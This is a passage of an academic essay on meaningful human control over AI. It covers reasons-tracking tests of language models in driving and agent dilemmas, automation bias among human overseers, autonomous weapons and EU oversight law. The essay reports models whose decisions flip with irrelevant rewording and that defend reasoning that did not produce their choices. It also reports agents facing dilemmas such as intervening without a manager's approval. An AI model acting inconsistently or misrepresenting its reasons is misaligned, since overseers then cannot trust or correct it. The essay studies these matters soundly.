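At present, designers often make this choice, sometimes without presenting it as a moral decision. Wang writes that engineers in automated driving use test scenarios to set the weights for safety, comfort and progress, and that no one claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear risk. Setting weights is only one of the places where such choices arise. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, look for vague standards in the design, training and deployment of AI systems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of "values laundering", in which an algorithm's apparent neutrality obscures a choice between values.

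Designers can avoid this if they separate the technical work from the choice. Wang describes a project on allocating donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access but increases transport time and risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, ruled out those that other policies beat, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once someone has chosen a policy, the algorithm can rank patients automatically. This arrangement would also suit cars, because there is no time to consult anyone in traffic.

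Chang would have the machine stop and wait for the user to choose whenever the options are on a par. Kozlovski notes that this could make a system much less useful if such cases are as common as Raz thought. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would also be dangerous. A school, however, has weeks to appoint a teacher. Its software could report that the reasons do not settle the choice between Ines and Paul and leave the decision to the head teacher, within a standard the school has already published.

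The system itself could also choose, either at random or by revising its own objectives until it preferred one option. Wang knows of no technology that lets a machine revise its objectives as people do when they deliberate, and doubts whether we should want one. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reports Chang's view that a machine can predict how we would commit but cannot commit for us. The tracking condition is another reason against letting the system choose, because a system that created its own reason to prefer Ines would not be following a human reason.

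Random selection is easier to defend. Wang suggests that it partly releases the agent that uses it from accountability, but it does not release a school that knowingly adopts a lottery for close cases. The school must expect to answer for using the lottery, just like a person who tosses a coin over an important matter.

### What can the responsible person answer?

Kozlovski argues that underdetermination also makes the tracing condition harder to meet, because knowing a system's reasons may not enable a person to answer for what it did. Accountability is affected least, since it may be enough to show that the system did not act on a clearly bad reason, such as an applicant's race.

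Answerability is more difficult. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning program that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. When the user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness, it answers no, and adds that sweetness was a good reason to choose the pear. The user now knows what is good about the banana but not why the program recommended it over the pear. A doctor whose system recommends giving an organ to one patient and not another would be in the same position. She could cite the first patient's age, but other factors favour the second.

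A person who finds no decisive reason against a recommendation may simply go along with it. The decision then no longer expresses their own values, which also weakens attributability.

Kozlovski's standard for answerability may be too high. He assumes that a justification must show how the chosen option compares with the alternatives, but Raz's clarinettist could not meet this standard either. As *Beyond Rationalism* explains, Raz accepts that people's reasons typically do not fully explain why they chose one option over another. Yet we don't usually conclude that people cannot answer for their choice of career. Chang objects that Raz makes rational choice too easy, because a reason that does not make the pear better than the banana cannot justify choosing the pear. But even if a justification needs something more, a commitment or a published rule could provide it.

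Suppose the software selects Ines and Paul asks why. The head teacher could reply that both applicants were good enough, that the reasons did not settle which one to choose, and that the school had decided beforehand to put knowledge of physics first in such cases. This reply lets Paul challenge the rule, his scores or the claim that the decision was close. It doesn't prove that Ines was better, because no such proof exists.

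The head teacher could not give this answer if Ines had taken the short course and the software had displayed only the totals of 7.60 and 7.50. She would probably tell Paul, wrongly, that Ines was the better applicant. Answerability fails here because the software did not show that the reasons left the choice open, and nobody had knowingly decided how to resolve it. The tracing condition should therefore require the responsible person to understand when the reasons do not settle a choice and how the system then chooses.

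This matters more when many people use the same system. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts our values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. If five hundred schools used software with a hidden weight of 55 per cent on physics, applicants like Paul would lose to applicants like Ines every time. Each decision would be reasonable by itself, so someone would have to compare many of them to discover the preference.

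## Can we measure whether a system follows someone's reasons?

We can test the tracking condition by changing one reason, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the system's behaviour changes in the right direction. A tester could look for a hidden preference in hiring software the same way, by entering the same application twice, changing only the physics score, and seeing how far the ranking moves. This would find the preference faster than having five hundred schools compare their decisions.

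The tester should also change things that are not reasons, such as the wording of the application, and check that the behaviour stays the same. Together, these checks test Nozick's two conditionals experimentally. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds a requirement called "moral robustness", which says that morally significant changes in behaviour should be proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. A car that slowed slightly for a child and braked hard for a pigeon would fail this requirement, even though it would be right to slow down for both.

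Someone has to decide beforehand which direction is right, and this depends on whose reasons count. An experiment can't settle that question, so it matters how each study answered it. The driving studies below all come from researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

### Should the car overtake the cyclist?

Several of these studies use a scene from a real video. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta stays behind a slow cyclist because double solid lines forbid it to enter the empty opposite lane. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) presented a version of this scene to three vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text. Each model received a picture and a written description of the traffic, and had to choose between overtaking and staying behind.

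The reasons came from earlier interviews with experts on automated vehicles and fell into thirteen kinds, including safety, obeying rules, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The instructions put avoiding physical harm first and had the model weigh the rest against one another. The "right" answer also came from the experts, a clear majority of whom recommended overtaking despite the ban.

Without the list of reasons, none of the models overtook. With the list, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini in 15, and the smallest, GPT-4.1-nano, in none. When the instructions also told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, or to explore each option as a separate branch, it overtook in all 30.

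The list clearly had an effect, but all thirteen reasons always appeared together, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered. Suryana and colleagues then kept the model and instructions that agreed best with the experts, so the agreement is partly a result of selection. The scoring also gave no credit for staying behind, even though a car that stays behind follows the legislature's reasons. Staying behind would probably have been the right answer under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, which let the law override a driver's wishes.

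The next stage varied the circumstances separately. Suryana and colleagues added an oncoming car and changed how many seconds away it was, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and how long the car had already followed the cyclist. They also varied whether the model had to keep its explanation to a few sentences. GPT-4.1 made 30 decisions for each of 120 combinations. From these 3,600 decisions they estimated how much each change, made alone, would alter the chance of overtaking:

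| Change | Chance of overtaking | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following, unlimited explanation) | 12.4% | |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% | Rise |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% | Rise |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% | Rise |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% | Rise |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% | No change |

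The model responded strongly and in the right direction to the safety gap, but in the wrong direction to the passenger's hurry. Suryana and colleagues had expected the hurry to produce a rise because people under time pressure take more risks. That describes how drivers behave, but a hurry may not be a good reason to take a risk. Someone who thinks it never is would expect no change, and neither view explains why the model produced a fall.

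The time spent following the cyclist made no statistically significant difference, but the range of times may have been too narrow to show one. According to the study, cyclists become uncomfortable after 10 seconds, so even the shortest delay was long enough to bother the cyclist.

The effect of a car waiting behind was less consistent than it appears in the table. In an earlier check with no oncoming traffic, adding a car behind reduced overtaking from 23 runs in 30 to 12. It is hard to see why a waiting car would count against overtaking when the road ahead is clear, even if it might count in favour of overtaking in some situations and against it in others.

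The most worrying result is in the last row. Limiting the length of the model's explanation almost eliminated overtaking, although that length is no reason to overtake or to stay behind. By the study's equation, the limit would cut the chance of overtaking from 74 per cent to about 4 per cent, even with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away. A real car would need the limit, because in the earlier checks the model took 17 to 20 seconds to answer without it and 4 to 6 seconds with it.

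With short explanations, the model stays behind almost regardless of how far away an oncoming car is. A demonstration could easily hide this. When Suryana and colleagues ran the system in a driving simulator with short explanations, it overtook on a clear road and stayed behind when a car was coming, which looks sensible.

In the earlier checks, the model wrote in all 360 explanations that overtaking was illegal, whether or not it had chosen to overtake, so a mention of the law did not show that the law had affected the decision.

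The study also tested how the models respond to written descriptions, since the picture stayed the same whether the text put the oncoming car 1.7 or 8.5 seconds away. A system could follow reasons perfectly in such a test and still fail to detect the cyclist on a real road. The three models were already out of date when the study appeared. Newer ones may do better, and anyone can repeat the test on them.

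### Scoring a path by several people's reasons

Engineers can also write people's reasons into a formula and score each path a car might take. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, give a path T the score

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(T)

Here Fᵢⱼ(T) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the path satisfies person i's reason j, averaged over the moments of the journey. The weight αᵢⱼ is how important that reason is to the person, and the weight wᵢ is how important the person is. The balance function B(w) is 1 when everyone has equal weight and falls to 0 if anyone's weight is 0.

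They apply this to a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, chosen because their priorities conflict when a car is waiting to overtake the cyclist. Each has one reason. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), by the same researchers, gives thresholds based on published studies of cyclists and drivers. The cyclist dislikes having a car within 8 metres, and dislikes it more after 5 seconds. The driver loses patience after 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. Past each threshold, the score falls by about 18 per cent for each further second or metre.

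Suppose a car has been 6 metres behind a cyclist for 12 seconds. It can stay there, or it can overtake. If it overtakes, two seconds from now it will be 1.5 metres from the cyclist and 1 metre over the centre line, and two seconds later it will be 15 metres ahead and back in its lane. The driver's score now is e^(−0.2 × (12 − 10)) = 0.67. If the car stays behind, this drops to 0.45 and then 0.30, which gives an average of 0.47. If it overtakes, the last value is 1 and the average is 0.71. The same calculation for all three people, with equal weights, gives:

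| | Stay behind | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Driver | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Cyclist | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| **Total score** | **0.53** | **0.68** |

So the car should overtake. Suryana and colleagues got the same result in their simulation of four paths, where staying behind scored lowest. But the overtake that passed closest to the cyclist scored highest, and the example suggests why. Another metre of space would raise the cyclist's score at the moment of passing by only 0.01, because the long wait has already made that score so low. It would also put the car another metre over the line and lower the policymaker's score by 0.15, but few real cyclists would give up the metre of space to avoid that.

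The balance function does not protect the cyclist either. It is meant to prevent the car from ignoring anyone, but it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and cannot change which path scores best. If someone's weight is zero, every path scores zero.

In the companion study, the car looks for a new path whenever anyone's score falls below 0.7, and the software can temporarily reduce the penalty for entering a forbidden lane. Without this mechanism, the simulated car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the driver's impatience brought their score below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds, which made the car more likely to break the lane rule. The car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

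These scores measure how well a path fits the formulas. A car that always overtook would score just as well in this scene, so a test of tracking would also have to change the scene, for example by adding oncoming traffic. And if the car uses the formulas to choose its path, a high score shows only that the software works as designed. Asking cyclists is the obvious way to find out whether the formulas match what they care about. Suryana and colleagues recommend studying how people interpret a car's actions and whether they feel that it tracks their reasons. They also acknowledge that a police officer might regard crossing the line as simply illegal, not as a matter of degree.

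### What drivers feel

Other studies have asked drivers about their experience. As an early step, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. They found passages about feeling safe or unsafe and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It had not in any of the 37 passages about feeling unsafe, or in 13 of the 54 about feeling safe. One driver felt safe because he or she kept a foot on the pedal, ready to override sudden braking. Being able to intervene let this driver feel safe even though the car had not followed the driver's reasons.

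George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared drivers' feelings with measurements of what they did. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, from the university's student and research community, wore virtual-reality headsets and steered a simulated car on a rural road, with no control over anything but the steering. In every automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and the driver had to prevent a crash. In half of these trials, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other half, the software gave up control when the driver pushed hard enough. After each trial, drivers rated their agreement from 1 to 10 with several statements, including that they had enough control and that the vehicle had understood their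 intentions.

The researchers predicted fifteen links between what drivers did and how they felt, and the data supported one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the vehicle had understood them. Slower reactions to the failure went with a stronger feeling of control, a significant link in the opposite direction from the prediction. With fifteen tests and only 24 drivers, this could be chance. Drivers also reacted faster and tended to report more control in the mode where they shared the wheel throughout, which points the other way. Still, George and colleagues accept that feeling in control does not prove that a driver is in control.

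In the experiment, the car responded to the driver's hands, but the software followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone's intentions. Drivers who felt understood had wanted to go roughly where the recording was going, and the recording would have been the same if they had wanted something else. A manufacturer could therefore improve such ratings by softening the steering, without making the software respond to any additional reasons.

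Drivers also felt responsible in both modes. The instructions had told them to intervene when the system behaved unsafely, and George and colleagues suggest that this was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system's limitations may have made intervening hard. Because the study was about the interaction between driver and car, it considered only the driver's reasons and treated the motorcyclist, who had the most to lose, only as something to avoid.

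### Tests outside driving

The closest equivalent outside driving is a test of language models acting as agents. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, designed it to find out whether a model's decisions are coherent, without assuming that any particular decision is right. They gave nine models three dilemmas:

- An agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene without the manager's approval.
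- A support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost.
- An agent for a financial service must decide whether to answer a question about personal data directly or send a link to the privacy policy, as the company prefers.

They wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of stakes. They also wrote versions in which everyone concerned agreed on what to do. Each model made 10,500 decisions.

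Some of the results look like tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when the extra fee was trivial, and in 2 per cent when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, rising stakes moved decisions fairly steadily in one direction or left them about the same. (A model that ignores the stakes completely gets full marks on this measure, so a high score does not prove responsiveness.)

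But rewording a dilemma, without changing the stakes or any morally relevant fact, could change how often a model chose an option by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the difference exceeded 50 points in at least one case. The effect of explanation length in CARE-Drive was therefore not unique to driving.

The data question shows why coherence is not enough for tracking. Claude Sonnet almost always gave the customer the direct answer they wanted, while another model, Kimi K2.6, followed the company's preference in 85 to 90 per cent of runs. Their overall scores were nearly the same, 0.81 and 0.80. By design, the test includes no standard for whose reasons should prevail.

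Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic result with a different task in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat history. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content stayed much the same. This is evidence that the models recognise reasons (receptivity), not that they act on them (reactivity). A model might list the customer's small pension every time and still recommend the upgrade when the wording changed.

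A good defence of a decision also doesn't show that the reasons in the defence produced it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) found that models could defend their moral reasoning against hostile questions, even though they had failed coherence tests like those of Libert and colleagues. An official who interviewed such a system about one decision could be reassured but learn little about what it would decide if someone rephrased the case.

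### When a cue and a reason come apart

A system that passed all these tests might still be responding to something that usually accompanies a reason, as the wolf-recognition program responded to snow. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this worry, known as the "facsimile problem," in which it is hard to tell whether a language model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

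CARE-Drive, for instance, varied the text about the car behind, so the change in overtaking can be attributed to that text. But the experiment can't show whether the model responded to the other driver's delay or merely associated waiting cars with overtaking. A better test would keep the cue but remove the reason. The text could mention a car behind but add that it is parked, or say that the passenger was in a hurry until the meeting was cancelled. If the model's decisions stay the same, it was responding to the words rather than the reasons.

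Libert and colleagues did something similar with the data question. In one version, the company's legal team reported errors in the internal documents, and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet had seemed to follow the customer's wish for a direct answer in the original dilemma, but here it sometimes gave the details even though the customer no longer wanted them.

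It seems that a machine need not respond to a reason as a reason, since even a speed limiter can be part of a system that responds to reasons. But engineers know how a speed limiter works and can predict when it will fail. Nobody can yet reliably predict when a large language model will fail, so the evidence has to come from tests, which cover only the wordings and situations that someone thought to try.

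Testers also have to vary the right reasons. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. The head of a research group in their example might test her agent by changing her instructions, and find that it obeys every time. To test whether it follows her reasons as a supervisor, she should keep the instructions the same and move a student's thesis deadline to tomorrow. If the agent still offers the student a meeting next week, it is tracking her instructions but not her reason for giving them.

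## How much control and understanding is enough?

Suppose the head of the research group repeats this test a hundred times, and her agent brings the student's meeting forward in ninety of them. She now knows how closely the agent follows her reason, but not whether ninety is enough. That also depends on whether she knows about the other ten cases and has a chance to correct them before the student's deadline.

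Control over a system depends on how reliably the system responds to reasons, how well a person understands it, and how able that person is to act. Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary separately. For example, a pilot may understand an autopilot perfectly but have no time to overrule it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that we may need a threshold of reliability for a given purpose, but they don't set one. Kozlovski points out that their account is just as vague about understanding, which could mean knowing how a system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic.

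### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza faced a similar problem with people and compared three standards. People are strongly reasons-responsive if, given sufficient reason to act differently, they would recognise it and act on it. In one of their examples, Jennifer goes to a basketball game. If she had a deadline to meet, she would know she ought to stay at home but would go anyway, out of weakness of will. She fails the strong standard, yet she seems responsible for going. The standard would also excuse anyone who does wrong despite having sufficient reason not to, which includes most of the people we want to blame.

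Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Jennifer meets this standard because she would stay at home if the ticket cost $1,000. A man who kills people with a sabre, and would spare a victim only for smoking a particular kind of pipe, might also meet it. The moderate standard excludes him because the reasons he recognises form no understandable pattern. Jennifer still counts as responsible under the moderate standard, because it too requires a person to act on a sufficient reason in only one possible situation.

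This low bar for reacting makes sense for people because we can blame Jennifer if she could respond to a reason and doesn't. We can't blame a car that is able to brake for pedestrians but fails to brake for this one, and the pedestrian is still hurt. For the machine, what matters is how often it responds in the conditions where people use it, and the moderate standard doesn't specify how often that must be.

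A single accuracy figure would not tell a commander enough about a weapon, because the share of its targets who are civilians also depends on who is in the area. Suppose its sensor correctly marks 99 per cent of combatants as targets and wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilians. In a town with 100 combatants and 9,900 civilians, it marks 99 of each, so half of its targets are civilians. At a front with 9,900 combatants and 100 civilians, the same sensor marks 9,801 combatants and one civilian.

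In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) expects that an autonomous weapon will have to be many times more competent than a human doing the same job, because hundreds or thousands of copies could make the same mistake.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed a general rule in 2016: society should reduce the total risk from a technology, minimise the risk to each person, and set the tolerance for failure "as low as technologically feasible". If it does, they argue, it is morally acceptable that some accidents will be nobody's fault, just as a bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some such cases are acceptable but think the rule comes close to begging the question. Bridge builders have accepted standards of reasonable care, but the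 dispute is about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI.

### Does responsibility come in degrees?

Moderate responsiveness sets a single threshold for responsibility, but we often blame people to different degrees. David Brink and Dana Nelkin, in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), base responsibility on having a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. This requires normative competence, the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, and situational control, which a threat can take away. Both can be partial, so a person can be partly responsible. In *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* (2021), Brink treats deserved blame as the product of how wrong the act was and how responsible the person was for it. Someone who was barely able to avoid a serious wrong may therefore deserve no more blame than someone who freely committed a minor one.

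In *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility* (2013), Justin Coates and Philip Swenson suggest comparing degrees of responsibility by asking how different the circumstances would have to be before the person reacted to a sufficient reason to act differently. Fred, who would leave his house only if it were on fire, is less responsible for missing the wedding than someone who would have gone if his daughter had telephoned and begged. We can compare overseers in the same way. One recruiter would overrule a program after noticing that it had ranked a strong applicant last, while another would do so only if it ranked a blank application first. Both could react, but the first has more control.

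Treating control as a matter of degree is useful in organisations, where several people usually have some control and nobody has all of it. It also fits the proposal by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that responsibility should be proportional to a person's ability and authority. Thresholds are still needed, because a court must decide whether to convict and an employer whether to dismiss. Responsibility gaps can also remain. If a designer, a manager and a recruiter are each slightly responsible for years of discrimination, the harm may warrant more blame than any of them deserves.

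### Enough for what?

How much control and understanding is enough depends on what the control is for. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what it is for. Davidovic identifies five common purposes and sketches how they lead to different institutional designs.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, assign the human three roles. One is the "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. Researchers have found image-recognition systems that mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, so even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall could make some that any soldier would have avoided. To be a good fail-safe, an operator must notice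 the error and have time to stop the attack, but doesn't need to know why the software made the error.

As an "accountability attractor", the human makes it possible to assign criminal responsibility justly. This role requires more understanding, because a conviction for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. If the weapon makes a strange perceptual error, the commander can plausibly say that nobody could have expected it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the suggestion that the state could compensate the victims instead, because a criminal trial also condemns the individual who did wrong.

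The human's role as a "moral agency enactor" is to ensure that decisions about people's lives are not left to a machine. Susanne Burri objects that a lethal robot is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that deciding whether to kill someone involves more than checking that the person is a legitimate target. If they are right, a machine cannot replace the human decision, however reliable it is, and an operator who approves every target in two seconds is not really deciding whether to kill.

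Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore reject a single level of control for all weapons. Human supervision may be enough for Israel's Iron Dome or Germany's MANTIS when they shoot down incoming shells and missiles. A low level of control is harder to justify for Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for enemy radar for up to nine hours. In that time, the enemy could move a radar next to a school. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a high level of human control by default, with exceptions only where states agree that less control would still fulfil all three roles.

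Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal is sensible for weapons, but the roles it gives people conflict more easily than it suggests. Someone put in a system so that a court can convict them may have little ability to prevent harm, like the operators Elish compared to crumple zones. The proposal avoids this problem only because it requires that the blame be just.

Dan Saxon's list of what a general must consider before releasing an autonomous weapon concerns all three thresholds. The general must judge how accurate the weapon is, how it compares with weapons that people operate, whether civilians may be present, whether the mission needs closer supervision, and whether someone could switch the weapon off at once. This requires a great deal of understanding, and Saxon expects it to add to the general's already heavy mental load.

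The United Nations expert group set a lower standard in a 2018 statement that Devitt quotes. An operator should know the weapon's characteristics, be "assured" that they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions and comply with the law. This standard is lower because the operator can rely on somebody else's assurance, whereas Saxon's general has to make the judgement personally.

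The better standard depends partly on the kind of knowledge the job needs. Devitt uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable skill, and reflective knowledge, which includes an understanding of how one knows. A fighter pilot, for example, may know how to evade detection without being able to explain how. Devitt suggests that an autonomous drone could navigate on uncertain beliefs but should have reflective knowledge, with appropriate human input, before using lethal force. A similar rule for human overseers would let them rely on a system's record for routine decisions but require them to understand its reasons for grave ones.

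### Four responsibility gaps

When an overseer falls short, other kinds of responsibility besides blame can be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. They call two of these gaps in "accountability", but both concern the duty to explain, or answerability.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
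| Moral accountability | A person able to explain their reasons to others | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient |
| Public accountability | A public official able to answer to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits of their product |

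The gaps have different causes, so closing one may leave the others open. Public accountability can fail even when the software is simple. A benefits officer who once decided cases in person now applies rules written by programmers, who may work for a contractor that refuses to disclose the rules. Explaining the algorithm would do little to help a citizen who cannot find out whom to ask.

The gap in active responsibility concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Some people don't recognise their duty, like a technology manager who sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job. Others know their duty but cannot fulfil it. For example, soldiers who know the laws of war may still use a new weapon unlawfully because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Understanding the weapon better would help soldiers who lack training, but it would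 not help them resist pressure.

### Herbert and April

A hiring case shows how understanding affects responsibility. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine Herbert, a human resources manager who chooses among applicants for a senior job. If he rejects April because she is a Black woman, he is clearly to blame. In a second version, he rejects her because of a recommendation from a program that is biased against Black women. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the program, and Herbert justifiably believes it has no such bias.

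Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible for an action only under descriptions they know or are in a position to know. Someone who turns on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution. In the same way, Herbert is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses. He is not accountable for it, because he could not know about it. He cannot answer for it, because he can explain only why he followed the program, not why the program ranked April low. The discrimination is also not attributable to him, because it expresses none of his values.

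Some responsibility remains. Herbert chose to rely on the program, and he owes April an explanation of that choice. If he followed its advice without opening her application, that is evidence of how seriously he takes his job. The company also chose how much to rely on the accreditation and whether to test the program on its own applicants.

Baum and colleagues argue that an explanation of the recommendation would help make Herbert responsible. If it showed that the program had counted April's race against her, he would be in a position to know that rejecting her on this basis was discrimination. If the program had instead used her university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might notice that the university was historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and check how the program had ranked similar applicants. If he didn't know that software could discriminate in this way, he might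 learn nothing from the explanation, and whoever should have trained him might be responsible.

An explanation matters even more when Herbert and the program disagree. Suppose Herbert had put April among his top three for her grades, her languages and her experience abroad, but the program leaves her out of its three. The program may be biased, or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so choosing between his own judgment and the program's would be arbitrary. He couldn't even reliably sabotage the company by hiring a bad candidate, because he doesn't know which candidate is bad.

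This is a strong argument for giving Herbert reasons, but he could also learn what he needs to know without an explanation of each recommendation. He could resubmit April's application under a different name, or compare how often the program recommends applicants of different races. These checks might reveal the bias even if nobody could explain a single ranking. They support the view Santoni de Sio defended in 2024 that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

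An explanation may also make Herbert blameworthy without helping April. Once it is on his screen, he is in a position to know about the bias. If he skims it and rejects her anyway, there is no longer a gap in culpability, but she still doesn't get the job.

### Do human overseers catch errors?

The evidence from hiring is discouraging, because people who review an AI system's advice can adopt its bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for sixteen occupations with advice from simulated AI systems. People who worked alone or with an unbiased system chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, people chose applicants of that race up to 90 per cent of the time. Even those who thought the advice poor or unimportant sometimes followed its bias.

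Professional experience may not solve the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The overseers were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair.

In medicine, it is easier to say which answers are wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

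| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group erred more than half the time. These radiologists could see the images and were free to disagree.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. Advice from a systematically biased model reduced this to about 62 per cent. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy was about 64 per cent, a difference that could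 be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be systematically biased, so many of them were in the position of an untrained Herbert.

Highlighted X-rays are not the kind of reasons Baum and colleagues want, and a sentence such as "I ranked her lower because of her postcode" might work better. But the result is evidence against assuming that any explanation will make an overseer a good fail-safe.

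In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to reduce performance. As systems improve, it will therefore become harder to justify a human overseer by average accuracy alone. The better justification is that a person can catch rare errors, although a tired person who has seen a thousand good recommendations is likely to miss them.

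### Can oversight wear out the overseer?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that working inside such systems also weakens people's moral judgement. People tend to use quick, automatic reasoning with computers, which leads them to ignore doubt and missing evidence. Operators need time to form a mental picture of how a system behaves, but frequent software updates can make that picture out of date. When they must decide within seconds, they have no time for moral deliberation. Schwarz fears that operators will gradually lose the ability to make moral decisions and feel their weight.

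If Schwarz is right, an overseer who has enough control on the first day may not have enough two years later. Schwarz identifies plausible causes of such a decline but does not measure anyone's moral judgement over time, and much of the cited research on trust in computers predates current AI.

The evidence that people lose other skills is better. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so another change may explain the drop, and it measured the detection of growths rather than moral judgement. Still, it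 suggests that a hospital or an army should not assume that people will keep a skill they rarely have to use.

Organisations could respond by giving overseers regular practice without the system. An army could have operators decide on simulated attacks unaided and discuss the hard ones afterwards. The army would lose some of the speed that made the system attractive.

### What European law requires of overseers

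Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what human oversight of high-risk systems should involve. These include software for ranking job applicants. The provider must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and detect malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
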